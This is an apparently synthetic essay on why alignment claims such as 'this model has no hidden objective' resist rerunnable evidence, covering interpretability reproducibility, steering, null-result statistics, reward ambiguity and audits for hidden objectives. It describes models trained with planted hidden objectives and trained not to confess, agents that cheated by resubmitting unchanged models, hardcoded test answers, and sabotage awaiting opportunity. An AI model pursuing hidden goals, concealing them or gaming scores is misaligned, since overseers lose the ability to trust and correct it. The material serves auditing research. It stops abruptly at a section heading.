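# Alignment claims that cannot be turned into rerunnable evidence

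## What a rerunnable artifact shows, and three kinds of claim it does not reach

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and of finding out whether they do. The resulting claims range from narrow ones ("this prompt makes the model reveal a user's address") to ones about a whole system ("this model has no hidden objective"). A developer deciding whether to release a system, or a regulator reviewing the release, needs a way to check such claims without simply trusting whoever made them.

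The usual request is for an evidence artifact, an object that another party can rerun or inspect to check a finding. It might be code, a set of prompts with the model's outputs, a dataset, a mathematical proof, or an intervention on the model's activations (the numbers a network computes on its way from input to output). Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, describe a full bundle for a study in interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internals. It contains a plan stating the hypothesis and intended method, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code, and a report that links claims to evidence. The plan lets a reviewer notice when a researcher has replaced the intended method, without saying so, with one that gave more favourable results.

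Artifacts became more important once AI agents, models that plan and carry out work with tools, began doing research. Bai and colleagues examined 30 interpretability outputs, 20 from agents and 10 from human-written repositories. Over 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and in 80% the plan, code and conclusions were not fully consistent. In one case an agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72; the agent had scored only a subset of the examples. Such problems are hard to catch by reading alone. An automated reviewer that could run the code agreed with human experts more than 80% of the time, while versions that could not run it agreed about 45% of the time. Checking whether an agent reaches the same conclusion as a published paper does not help much either, because the agent may have memorised the paper or made an informed guess, as Haklay, Prakash and colleagues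 (2026) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*.

### Where success was measurable

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested automated research under close to ideal conditions. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, out of small open-weight models. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents saw their scores but never the test examples. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, send the result to a separate evaluator and try again, for up to 48 hours. The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance the method closed. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with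 a geometric mean, so neglecting any one benchmark sharply lowered the total.

For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on an additional benchmark that the agents did not know about, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers, but this comparison is loose because the humans had at most eight hours and no chance to iterate, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

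The agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them, so some of the checking moved from people to other models. Each agent had to write a short paper on its method before training. The system froze that paper before any result came in, and a monitoring model compared it with the code. A later automated pass flagged 39 methods for cheating, mostly because agents had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

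All of this depended on having a score to improve. Chen and colleagues limit their results to tasks "measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools" and warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They add that the benchmarks are only proxies for misbehaviour in deployment, and that agents have nothing to optimize against when a failure has no benchmark. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), an account of an earlier experiment, Anthropic says that it picked a problem with a single objective measure of success and that most alignment problems do not have one. It adds that the bottleneck could shift from coming up with ideas to evaluating them.

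### One artifact, step by step

An interpretability agent might report that an internal direction drives flattery in a chat model, and attach a script that removes the flattery. A model's activations at a given layer are a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a many-dimensional space. Subtracting the average point for non-flattering answers from the average for flattering ones gives a direction. The script pushes the activations against that direction while the model writes (researchers call this steering) and grades the answers before and after.

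Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, ran nearly this experiment on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Steering cut the mean sycophancy score on 64 held-out questions from 80.2 to 38.7, as graded by another language model. Sycophancy means flattering a user or agreeing with them regardless of the truth. Anyone with the weights and the script can repeat this. If they get similar scores, they have confirmed that the code works and that steering along this direction lowers this grader's score for this model and these questions. This is useful to confirm, because Bai and colleagues often found code that did not run.

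But the agent claimed that the direction *drives* flattery, which is a claim about how the model behaves without steering. To test this, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran the model under an instruction to be sycophantic, then replaced only the component along the direction with its value from a matched run under the opposite instruction. If the direction drove the behaviour, this swap should have removed most of the model's shift in preference towards the sycophantic answer, but it removed only 29.7%. Replacing everything except that component removed 48.5%, and replacing the whole state removed 80.8% (the figures do not add up because these are separate interventions). Steering along the direction does affect flattery, but the direction explains only part of the behaviour.

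A related test for refusal in the same model gave a very different result. After the researchers disabled the upstream connections that feed the refusal direction, restoring that one component recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal signal. Steering worked for both traits, so someone who reran only the steering scripts could not tell the good explanation from the partial one.

A drop in agreement after steering may not be a drop in flattery. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, notes at least three possible explanations. The steering direction might isolate deference to the user, push the model towards answering "no" to everything, or weaken agreement in general, with some kinds of agreement weakening more easily than others. Buchan steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct and asked it about both sides of each topic, for instance that the Earth is flat and that it is round. Agreement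 fell by 88.9% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, but by only 14.3% on true statements with a similar starting rate. This fits the third explanation. The usual test covers only the false side, which the model rarely agreed with even before steering, so it would have missed the drop in agreement with true statements. The word "flattery" may also be too broad, since *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites work that separates genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise.

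Rerunning an artifact does not check its warrant, the reason a checked artifact supports the claim it is cited for. The script returns the same numbers whether the warrant is good or bad. When researchers can turn part of a warrant into a new artifact, as both of these studies did, they should, but the new artifact then needs its own warrant. The swap experiment, for example, measured the model's preference between stored answers, not what it writes freely, and somebody has to judge how much that difference matters.

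For now, a person has to judge whether the evidence supports the claim. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020), a framework for arguing that engineered systems are safe, treats this step as a human assessment that the argument must document. Automation has not removed the need for that assessment. According to *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (2026), many of the remaining errors made by agents that review research software arise after the code runs, when the agent has to decide whether an output bears on the paper's claim.

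The agent that produced the finding is a bad choice of judge because it would be judging its own work. Human reviewers don't fully solve the problem. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that there are no clear criteria for judging how relevant a proxy result is to alignment, and that human judgement on this is systematically flawed. Training an agent on human approval makes this worse, since the errors that survive are the ones reviewers tend to miss. They also worry, separately, about errors in combining many such results. The best available judge is probably a reviewer who knows the method, had no part in the finding and writes down why the evidence supports the claim, so that others can at least challenge the reasoning.

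### Finding and not finding

One reproducible transcript of a model revealing a password stored in its instructions disproves the claim that it never does. Reviewers still have to agree that the transcript counts as a violation, but that is usually easy. No single artifact can prove the claim, and neither can a million clean transcripts, because the next prompt may produce a violation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes a parallel point about capabilities, that an evaluation sets a lower bound on what a system can do but does not demonstrate the absence of risk.

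A null result, meaning a search or test that found no violation, is still evidence. How much evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. It multiplies the prior odds:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{evidence} \mid H_0)}$$

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies this to a test of 520 prompts that produced no harmful answers. Let $H_1$ be that the model responds harmfully to 1 prompt in 1,000, and $H_0$ that it does so for 1 in 2,000, a rate the evaluator would accept. The chance of 520 harmless answers is $0.999^{520} \approx 0.59$ under $H_1$ and $0.9995^{520} \approx 0.77$ under $H_0$. The ratio of the first to the second is also about 0.77, so an evaluator who started at 50% on $H_1$ would move only to about 44%.

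A clean test is weaker evidence when the harm is rarer. If both rates are ten times lower, the same clean test gives a ratio of about 0.97. Getting the ratio down to 0.05 takes roughly 6,000 clean prompts at the original rates and 60,000 at the lower ones. By contrast, a single genuine, reproduced violation rules out the hypothesis that the model has none, because the probability of finding one would then be zero.

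The same ratio is a useful test of a warrant. Steering against the agent's direction would very likely lower the score if the direction drove flattery, but it would probably also lower the score if the direction were only a lever. So the steering script barely discriminates between the two, whereas the swap experiment does. Bloomfield and Rushby require evidence in general to discriminate between a claim and its negation. In most cases they recommend rough grades such as low, medium and high over numbers, which seems right for warrants, where there is seldom a frequency to measure. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that high final confidence can reflect a high prior, so reviewers should look at how much the evidence changed that confidence.

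### Three kinds of claim

An absence claim is a claim that a model lacks something, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that switches on behaviour someone trained in. The person making the claim can hand over the whole search, and a rerun will show that the search still finds nothing. But the rerun won't show whether the search would have found a backdoor if there were one. Searches for hidden objectives have the same problem.

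A universal claim is about the model's behaviour on every input in a stated set, for example "the model refuses to help make a nerve agent, whatever the user types in English". For such claims, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) worry in *Safety Cases* about inputs that are too rare to appear in an evaluation but common enough to turn up in deployment.

A counterfactual claim is hard to test because it says what the model would do in circumstances that nobody has produced or that nobody can safely produce. An example is "Given a real chance to copy its weights to an outside server, the model would not take it." Clymer and colleagues describe a system that behaves well while waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave. Both that system and a trustworthy one would be expected to produce clean transcripts, so the transcripts' likelihood ratio can be close to 1 however many there are.

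Ordinary safety statements often combine these three kinds of claim. For example, "This model will not sabotage its developer's research" is a claim that the model lacks a certain objective, and it applies to every task the model might receive and to opportunities it has never had.

### What "cannot be converted" can mean

People who say that an alignment claim cannot be turned into rerunnable evidence may mean one of three things, each with different practical consequences: that it is impossible in principle, that it is possible but would take too many resources, or that it is possible only for a weaker claim.

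Some claims cannot be turned into rerunnable evidence even in principle. One example is a claim about what an AI does when it has a real opportunity to cause serious harm. A safe test has to remove that opportunity, so no safe test can reproduce the situation the claim is about, whatever the budget. Bowkis and colleagues make the practical version of this point when they say that developers cannot safely put an advanced AI where it could cause serious harm and watch what it does.

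Many universal claims cover too many inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads), there are $10^{100}$ prompts exactly 20 tokens long. Running this finite set would settle the claim for those prompts, but nobody will ever do it. More money or a cleverer method can help, at least for smaller sets of inputs.

Often, though, it is more practical to check a weaker substitute claim. Clymer and colleagues describe how to do this for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a stated setting. To argue that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways it might do so and designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be capable of before it could carry them out. Developers then fine-tune the model on those tasks and show that it still fails. Other people can rerun all of this,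 but doing so does not show whether the red team thought of the strategies that matter, or whether fine-tuning drew out what the model can do.

A substitute claim does harm when people report it as the original claim. In the August study, Anthropic reported that automated researchers closed an average of 85% of the deception gap for one small model. That is a claim about benchmark scores, and other people can check it. It is different from the claim that the model does not deceive people, which nobody in that study made.

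## Stating the claim: what counts as an objective, which inputs, which conditions

Two reviewers could both accept "Model M has no hidden objective" and mean different things by it. One might mean the model alone, and the other might mean the model with its tools and a monitor. They might also disagree about whether one deliberate flaw in a million tasks would make the claim false. Whoever makes the claim should settle these points before collecting evidence and word the claim so that readers can see which parts nobody has tested.

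Clymer and colleagues define safety cases for an "AI macrosystem", which includes the models and the ordinary software and people around them, in a stated deployment setting. The developer argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period is below a threshold, such as 0.1%, and regulators would have to reassess the system before extending the period. For claims about objectives, it helps to also state what counts as a violation and to divide the setting into inputs and conditions. The table does this for M, here an imaginary coding agent that an AI company uses for its own research.

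| Field | What to write down | Entry for M |
|---|---|---|
| System | The exact model version, with the software, tools and people around it | M version 1.0 in the company's coding tool, with a second model monitoring its actions |
| Violation | What counts as a failure, precisely enough for two reviewers to agree | M covertly works towards an outcome that nobody at the company asked for, for example by planting a flaw in code or switching off a log |
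| Inputs | Everything the model might receive | Any task an employee can submit, including the files and web pages M opens while working on it |
| Conditions | Permissions, oversight and opportunities | Normal permissions, whether or not the monitor is working, including real chances to do serious harm unnoticed |
| Tolerated rate | How many violations are acceptable, and among which inputs | At most 1 in 100,000 of the tasks employees actually submit |
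| Period | How long the claim holds and what ends it early | Six months, or until someone retrains M or changes its tools |

If employees submit a million tasks in six months, M could commit ten violations without exceeding the rate. Clymer and colleagues set their threshold for the whole period, which can be far stricter. To keep the chance of even one violation below 0.1% over a million tasks, the rate per task would have to be about one in a billion. M could also meet a rate set for ordinary tasks while failing every time on some unusual task that employees rarely submit.

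Once the fields are filled in, the original sentence splits into the three kinds of claim. The absence claim is that M 1.0 contains no objective that would lead it to commit violations. The universal claim is that M commits no violations on any task in the set, or no more than the tolerated rate allows. The counterfactual claim is that M would still commit no violations if it had a real chance to do serious harm unnoticed.

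Any of these can be true while another is false. M could have a hidden objective but get no chance to act on it for six months, so its record would be clean although the absence claim was false. Or M could have no such objective and still plant a flaw because it followed instructions on a malicious web page. Good behaviour on ordinary tasks is also weak evidence of how M would act given a real opportunity if M behaves differently when it suspects a test. So the company needs separate evidence for each claim.

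### Why behaviour does not fix the objective

The table still leaves the word "objective" vague. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, the objective can be defined precisely as the reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher expected total reward. Later rewards are usually multiplied by a further factor of $\gamma$, less than 1, for each step before they are added to the total.

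It is not clear that language models contain anything like this. Even if M did, an auditor who knew exactly what M does in every situation it has faced could not work out the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied how to infer reward from behaviour and described a "degeneracy" in which a large set of reward functions makes the same observed policy optimal. The simplest example is a reward of zero, or any other constant, that the agent receives at every step for ever. All policies then earn the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the one the auditor observed.

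Less trivial cases matter more, such as when M has finished some code and can either submit it immediately or run the tests first. Let the discount factor be $\gamma = 0.5$. If M's objective is good code, its rewards might be 4 for submitting untested code, 0 for running the tests and 10 for submitting tested code. Submitting immediately is worth 4 and testing first is worth $0 + 0.5 \times 10 = 5$, so M runs the tests.

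Now suppose instead that M gets a reward of 2 for every action it takes until the task ends. Submitting immediately is worth 2 and testing first is worth $2 + 0.5 \times 2 = 3$. M again runs the tests first, but this time because it gets more reward for keeping the task going. Someone observing only this task couldn't tell which of the two rewards M had.

The second set of rewards comes from the first by a rule that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved to be safe for optimal behaviour. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number (a "potential"), and add the following to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$:

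$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The optimal policies stay exactly as they were. In the example, $\Phi$ is 2 before testing, 8 after testing and 0 once the task is over:

| Step | Original reward | Addition | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit untested code | 4 | $0.5 \times 0 - 2 = -2$ | 2 |
| Run the tests | 0 | $0.5 \times 8 - 2 = +2$ | 2 |
| Submit tested code | 10 | $0.5 \times 0 - 8 = -8$ | 2 |

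This works because the additions cancel along any path. Whatever potential the agent gains on arriving in a state, it loses on leaving. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and it is subtracted equally from every plan that starts there. Here both plans lose 2, so 5 and 4 become 3 and 2. Klassen (2016), in slides on this paper, notes that the same identity holds for every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. Other additions can change behaviour. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around its starting point.

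Whether the ambiguity does any harm depends on what happens outside the observed task. Suppose M gains a third option, stalling, which leaves it where it was. An M whose objective is good code gets nothing for stalling and still runs the tests. An M that gets 2 per action earns $2 + 1 + 0.5 + \dots = 4$ by stalling for ever, more than the 3 it gets from testing, so it never submits anything. If the rule above also covered the new step, stalling would earn $0.5 \times 2 - 2 = -1$ and M would behave well, but observations made before the option existed do not show whether the rule covers it. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) notes that, for language models too, two reward functions can produce identical outputs in training and encourage very different behaviour once the inputs change.

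*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several rewards can fit the data equally well, even when the data is infinite. It also cites findings that combining behaviour from several tasks reduces this ambiguity, so watching M in more varied tasks helps.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a problem that more tasks do not solve. The paper divides an agent into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. Auditors normally assume that the planner tries to get a high reward. Without that assumption, they could take the M that cares about good code, reverse the sign of all its rewards and give it a planner that picks the lowest total. Submitting immediately is now worth −4 and testing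 first −5, so M runs the tests. This M hates good code and always acts against its own preferences. It behaves exactly like the original M in every possible task, so no amount of observation can distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and reward. By this measure, the reversed M is not needlessly complicated, because two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. A planner that ignores its reward and outputs the observed behaviour is also very simple, and they argue that it is probably simpler than any realistic account of a person's values and biases. They conclude that the observer has to bring assumptions about what roughly rational behaviour looks like, because these cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

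The argument was originally about inferring human preferences. It also applies to models, though perhaps with less force, since auditors can look inside a model. The question raised by the reversed M also comes up in ordinary audits. When M writes a serious bug, somebody has to decide whether M was aiming for the bug or aiming for good code and failing, which is a judgement about M's planner as well as its reward.

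### How much ambiguity a Bayesian audit removes

If many rewards fit the observed behavior, an auditor can report all of them, with a probability for each. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) showed how to derive these probabilities from an expert's actions. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to auditing language models.

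They took a base model and trained a copy of it to be less toxic, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, so they knew the true objective. Both models then continued the same prompts for about 20 tokens. The audit had to infer the reward from the resulting pairs of texts. It represents each text $o$ as a list of features $\phi(o)$ taken from the language model, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, $\theta^\top \phi(o)$. It also assumes that the trained model prefers its own text $o^+$ to the base model's text $o^-$ with probability

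$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \sigma\big(\alpha\,\theta^\top(\phi(o^+) - \phi(o^-))\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. The audit starts with a bell curve centred on zero for each weight in $\theta$ and updates the curves on five batches of pairs in turn. Wide curves mean that many different rewards still fit.

The inferred reward favoured the trained model's text in 75% of pairs for Llama-3.2-1B and 77% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a second task, where training rewarded helpfulness, the figure was about 73% for both models. Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the log-determinant of the weights' covariance, which tracks the volume of rewards that remain plausible. For the smaller model on the toxicity task, it was −196 with one round and −897 with five.

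The reduction looks enormous because the figure adds up contributions from every weight. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in Llama-3.2-1B's internal state, the typical weight's standard deviation was only about 16% smaller. Accuracy on pairs did not improve (76.0% for one round, 75.2% for five), though the inferred reward got better at telling toxic from non-toxic texts one at a time. The narrowing also doesn't show that the audit is getting closer to the truth. Given the formula above and bell-curve starting beliefs, a properly fitted update can only narrow the curves or leave them unchanged, even when the pairs are labelled at random.

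Bou and colleagues ran a more convincing test by training the base model on the inferred reward and comparing the result with training on the real classifier. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the real classifier. The extra rounds evidently removed some ambiguity that mattered in practice.

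An auditor can also use the distribution to see where not to trust the inferred reward. When Bou and colleagues added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, the spread of plausible rewards identified the affected texts with a score of 0.86 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The toxicity classifier's own output scored only 0.55 to 0.58.

This audit's assumptions exclude much of the ambiguity described earlier. It treats each text as a single step, so rewards cannot shift between steps. It also rules out the reversed M by assuming that the model tends to choose higher rewards. The data do count against a reward of zero, which would predict a 50/50 choice for every pair. The five rounds reduce uncertainty only about the weights, assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of these particular features. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that this form is restrictive for complex behaviour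 and that they tested only small and mid-sized models, using a classifier as a substitute for ground truth.

For the claim about M, the bigger limitation is that the audit uses only behaviour that the chosen prompts elicit. If M has an objective that affects its actions only when a rare opportunity appears, that objective might not show up in any of the pairs, and the audit could return a narrow, confident distribution that leaves it out. *IR$^3$* (2026) combines the same kind of inference with interpretability to find the features responsible for reward hacking (getting a high reward in ways the designers did not intend). But it looks for those features in the reward it has reconstructed from behaviour, so it probably shares this limitation.

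### Could the claim do without the word "objective"?

The company might therefore prefer to drop the word "objective" and claim only that M commits no violations on the stated inputs under the stated conditions. If two objectives would produce the same behaviour in every circumstance, the company seems to have little reason to care which one M has. This is reasonable, and most of the table doesn't depend on any theory of objectives.

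"Every circumstance" includes the ones nobody has tested. We cannot tell from a record of M running the tests a thousand times what it will do when it can stall. From the hypothesis that M gets a reward for every action, we can predict that it will stall, even before anyone has offered it the option. Armstrong and Mindermann list this advantage, transfer to new environments, among the reasons to learn a reward instead of copying a policy. A company that drops the word "objective" can still include untested circumstances in its claim about behaviour. But then it needs some other reason to expect good behaviour there, and the universal and counterfactual claims are as hard to support as before.

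It would also lose a distinction that affects how to respond to a failure. If M writes a bug by mistake, better testing may be enough. If M planted the bug, the company has reason to distrust M's other work, including work that passed every test. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* likewise treats the cause of a harmful output as the relevant question in a safety audit, since the cause could be biased training data or a badly specified reward.

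So it seems better to keep the word "objective" and define it by the behaviour it predicts. For M, the company could define a hidden objective as an outcome nobody asked for that M steers towards across different tasks, keeps pursuing when the obvious route is blocked, and does not disclose when asked. It should then list such outcomes, for example staying in operation, weakening the monitor or gaining access to more systems. This turns part of the absence claim into specific predictions. An auditor can look for a preference for staying in operation by giving M chances to stall in many tasks. Unlisted objectives belong to the unchecked remainder, the part of the claim that no artifact in the file bears on. The company should say so next to the claim.

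## Reporting a search for a hidden objective that found nothing

Suppose the company has listed the outcomes M must not pursue, spent two weeks looking for signs of them and found none. To judge this result, a reader needs to know how often the same search would have succeeded if M did have such an objective. The company can't measure that on M, because it doesn't know the right answer for M. It can measure it on models for which it does know the answer:

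1. Train a set of planted-behaviour models, each with a known hidden behaviour. Researchers call these model organisms.
2. Prepare clean models that have had a similar amount of harmless training.
3. Fix the tools, the budget and the rule for what counts as a finding.
4. Give all the models to searchers who do not know which are which. The detection rate is the share of planted-behaviour models in which they find the behaviour, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean models in which they report one anyway.
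5. Run the same search on M and report the result with both rates.

The company can then replace the claim "M has no hidden objective" with "we found no hidden objective in M using a search that finds X% of planted objectives", and others can rerun every step.

The clean models need harmless fine-tuning because searchers could otherwise score well just by detecting which models had been fine-tuned. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained each clean model on the same user prompts as its counterpart with the planted behaviour, but with well-behaved answers.

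Clean models for an audit of M are hard to find. The obvious choice is a copy of M, but the company doesn't yet know whether M is clean, so an alarm about the copy could be a mistake or a real finding. The company could instead use an older model that it trusts, perhaps because it is too weak to hide much, but then it would be measuring the false-alarm rate on a different model.

### The 2025 auditing game

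Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an early test of people searching for a hidden objective. The test involved reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters. One team invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

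The model went on to exploit the other five, along with new errors that the team introduced only at test time. These behaviours are connected only by the model's knowledge that reward models score them highly, so Anthropic concluded that the model had a general objective of getting high scores. This is close to the definition suggested for M, since the model steered towards one outcome across very different tasks. The model readily admitted what it was doing at first, so the team also trained it never to admit it.

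Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing how their colleagues had trained it. After some open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded by finding the small part of the training data that described the reward models' errors, which took one researcher on the fastest team 90 minutes. The fourth team, which had no access to the training data, failed.

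The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into features that people can interpret more easily. But when Anthropic later used the same query in an ordinary search for training text with a similar meaning, it found the incriminating documents equally well. The game therefore mostly measured how well people find an objective that somebody has written down in the data. An objective that M picked up by accident in reinforcement learning might leave no such documents. Anthropic says that real models may not have a small set of data that explains what is wrong with them, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams.

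Three successes out of four also don't measure the false-alarm rate, because the game used a single model and that model did have the objective. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test that included clean models. A person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage their developer and flagged neither of two benign ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, and with only two clean models, a search that flags half of all clean models would still pass both one time in four.

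### AuditBench

Human teams are expensive, and nobody can reuse a team once it knows the answer. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a copy of the game's model so that others could test their tools on it, but that model contains only one objective. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human searchers with an agent and trained 56 models for it to investigate.

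The 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and cover 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in narrow circumstances. For example, one model gives purely positive feedback, but only to Anthropic researchers, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Most of the 14 would not count as objectives under the definition suggested for M. Becoming steadily more cheerful during a conversation, for instance, isn't an outcome that a model pursues by other routes when someone blocks it.

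Sheshadri and colleagues made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of discouraging confession. They trained half of the models on 3,000 conversation transcripts that show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and the other half on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which researchers had observed the behaviour.

The training to discourage confession used one language model to press for admissions and another to rewrite the answers, removing anything revealing. The milder version trained models to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger version used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), which also treats the original confessions as examples to avoid. Models trained with KTO confessed less.

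The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in most configurations it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and a run succeeded if another model judged that any guess matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs on every model with each of 13 tool configurations.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. In this tool, a helper model writes up to 100 plain-text openings, with no chat formatting, and the target continues them. On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the agent succeeded in 86.6% of runs with this tool. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this fits how those models were trained. A model that has read 40,000 documents about its own behaviour will probably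 write something similar when asked to continue a document.

The tools averaged 22.2% on the hardest models, which combined transcripts with KTO. Nine of the twelve tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Some failures came from the agent rather than its tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent had a simple version of the text-continuation tool, it never used the tool. In another case, the model being investigated cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. A sparse autoencoder turned up features about competitive programming formats, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles. A detection rate is therefore specific to the investigator, tools and budget used. A company with a stronger investigator might do much better than 58%, and should measure its own rate.

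The company should also use fresh models for this. The 58.0% figure is probably a little too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models and apparently left those 12 in the averages, and because the figure comes from the best of 13 configurations.

### What a null result is worth

Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that M has a hidden objective. Let $d$ be the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. If the search finds nothing, the earlier rule for updating odds gives a new probability of

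$$\frac{p\,(1-d)}{p\,(1-d)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

This example assumes a prior of 10%, chosen only for illustration, and no false alarms. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden objective and 900 are clean. An agent with a detection rate of 35.5% misses about 65 of the 100 and passes all 900 clean ones. So about 965 models pass, and 6.7% of those have a hidden objective. The table shows the same calculation for other detection rates, and again with a false-alarm rate of 20%.

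| Search | Detection rate | After a null result, no false alarms | After a null result, 20% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tool, hardest models | 22.2% | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| Chat alone, all models | 35.5% | 6.7% | 8.2% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 4.5% | 5.5% |
| Best tool, easiest models | 86.6% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Rate needed for 0.1% | 99.1% | 0.1% | 0.12% |

Even the best result on the easiest models leaves the probability of a hidden objective at 1.5%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require a search that misses fewer than one in a hundred planted objectives.

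Readers will disagree about the prior, so the company should also publish the likelihood ratio, $(1-d)/(1-f)$. For the best tool without false alarms, the ratio is 0.42, which would lower a prior of 50% to about 30% and a prior of 1% to about 0.4%.

The column without false alarms assumes a best case that nobody has established for AuditBench. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. The search also starts from the premise that there is a behaviour to find, and the investigator always submits ten guesses. It would do the same on a clean model, so the search as it stands cannot return a null result.

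To use this search on M, the company would have to add a step to test each guess and discard those that fail. That step would probably discard some correct guesses too, so the complete search's detection rate would be at most 58% and probably lower. The false-alarm rate would depend on how many wrong guesses survived. If it were as high as the detection rate, a null result would be equally likely whether or not the model had a hidden objective, so it would provide no evidence either way.

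Wrong guesses seem to be common here. One tool steered target models towards honesty, but they often falsely confessed to misalignment. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues also had a model scan 11,060 investigation transcripts for behaviours that nobody had planted. They could reliably reproduce only one, in which the model wrote the user's next message. They traced it to faulty training data, corrected the data and retrained the affected models. The other suspected behaviours reappeared in fewer than 1% of new samples. Rerunning a suspicious finding is therefore an easy way to remove many false alarms, though it could also remove a real behaviour that M shows very rarely.

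Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) measured false confessions in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. They trained a "student", a copy of the original Llama model, to imitate the answers that an AuditBench model with a planted behaviour gave to everyday requests. The idea is that the student learns about the behaviour faster than it learns to hide it. When asked directly about hidden goals, the planted models with the milder training against confession confessed in 22% of answers on average. Their students confessed in 65% at their best checkpoints. They then repeated the procedure with a clean model as the teacher. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, the student falsely confessed in at most 1.5% of answers. For the other two, self-promotion and wanting users to become emotionally attached, it did so in up to 16.5%.

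Most of those false confessions came from the question, not the imitation training. When pressed to name a secret goal, a clean model often makes one up, and maximising user engagement is an easy one to invent. A confession of that goal is therefore weaker evidence than a confession of hardcoding test answers. These are rates per answer, so the company would still need a rule for judging a model from its answers. But they suggest it should report false alarms separately for each outcome on its list.

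### Running the search again

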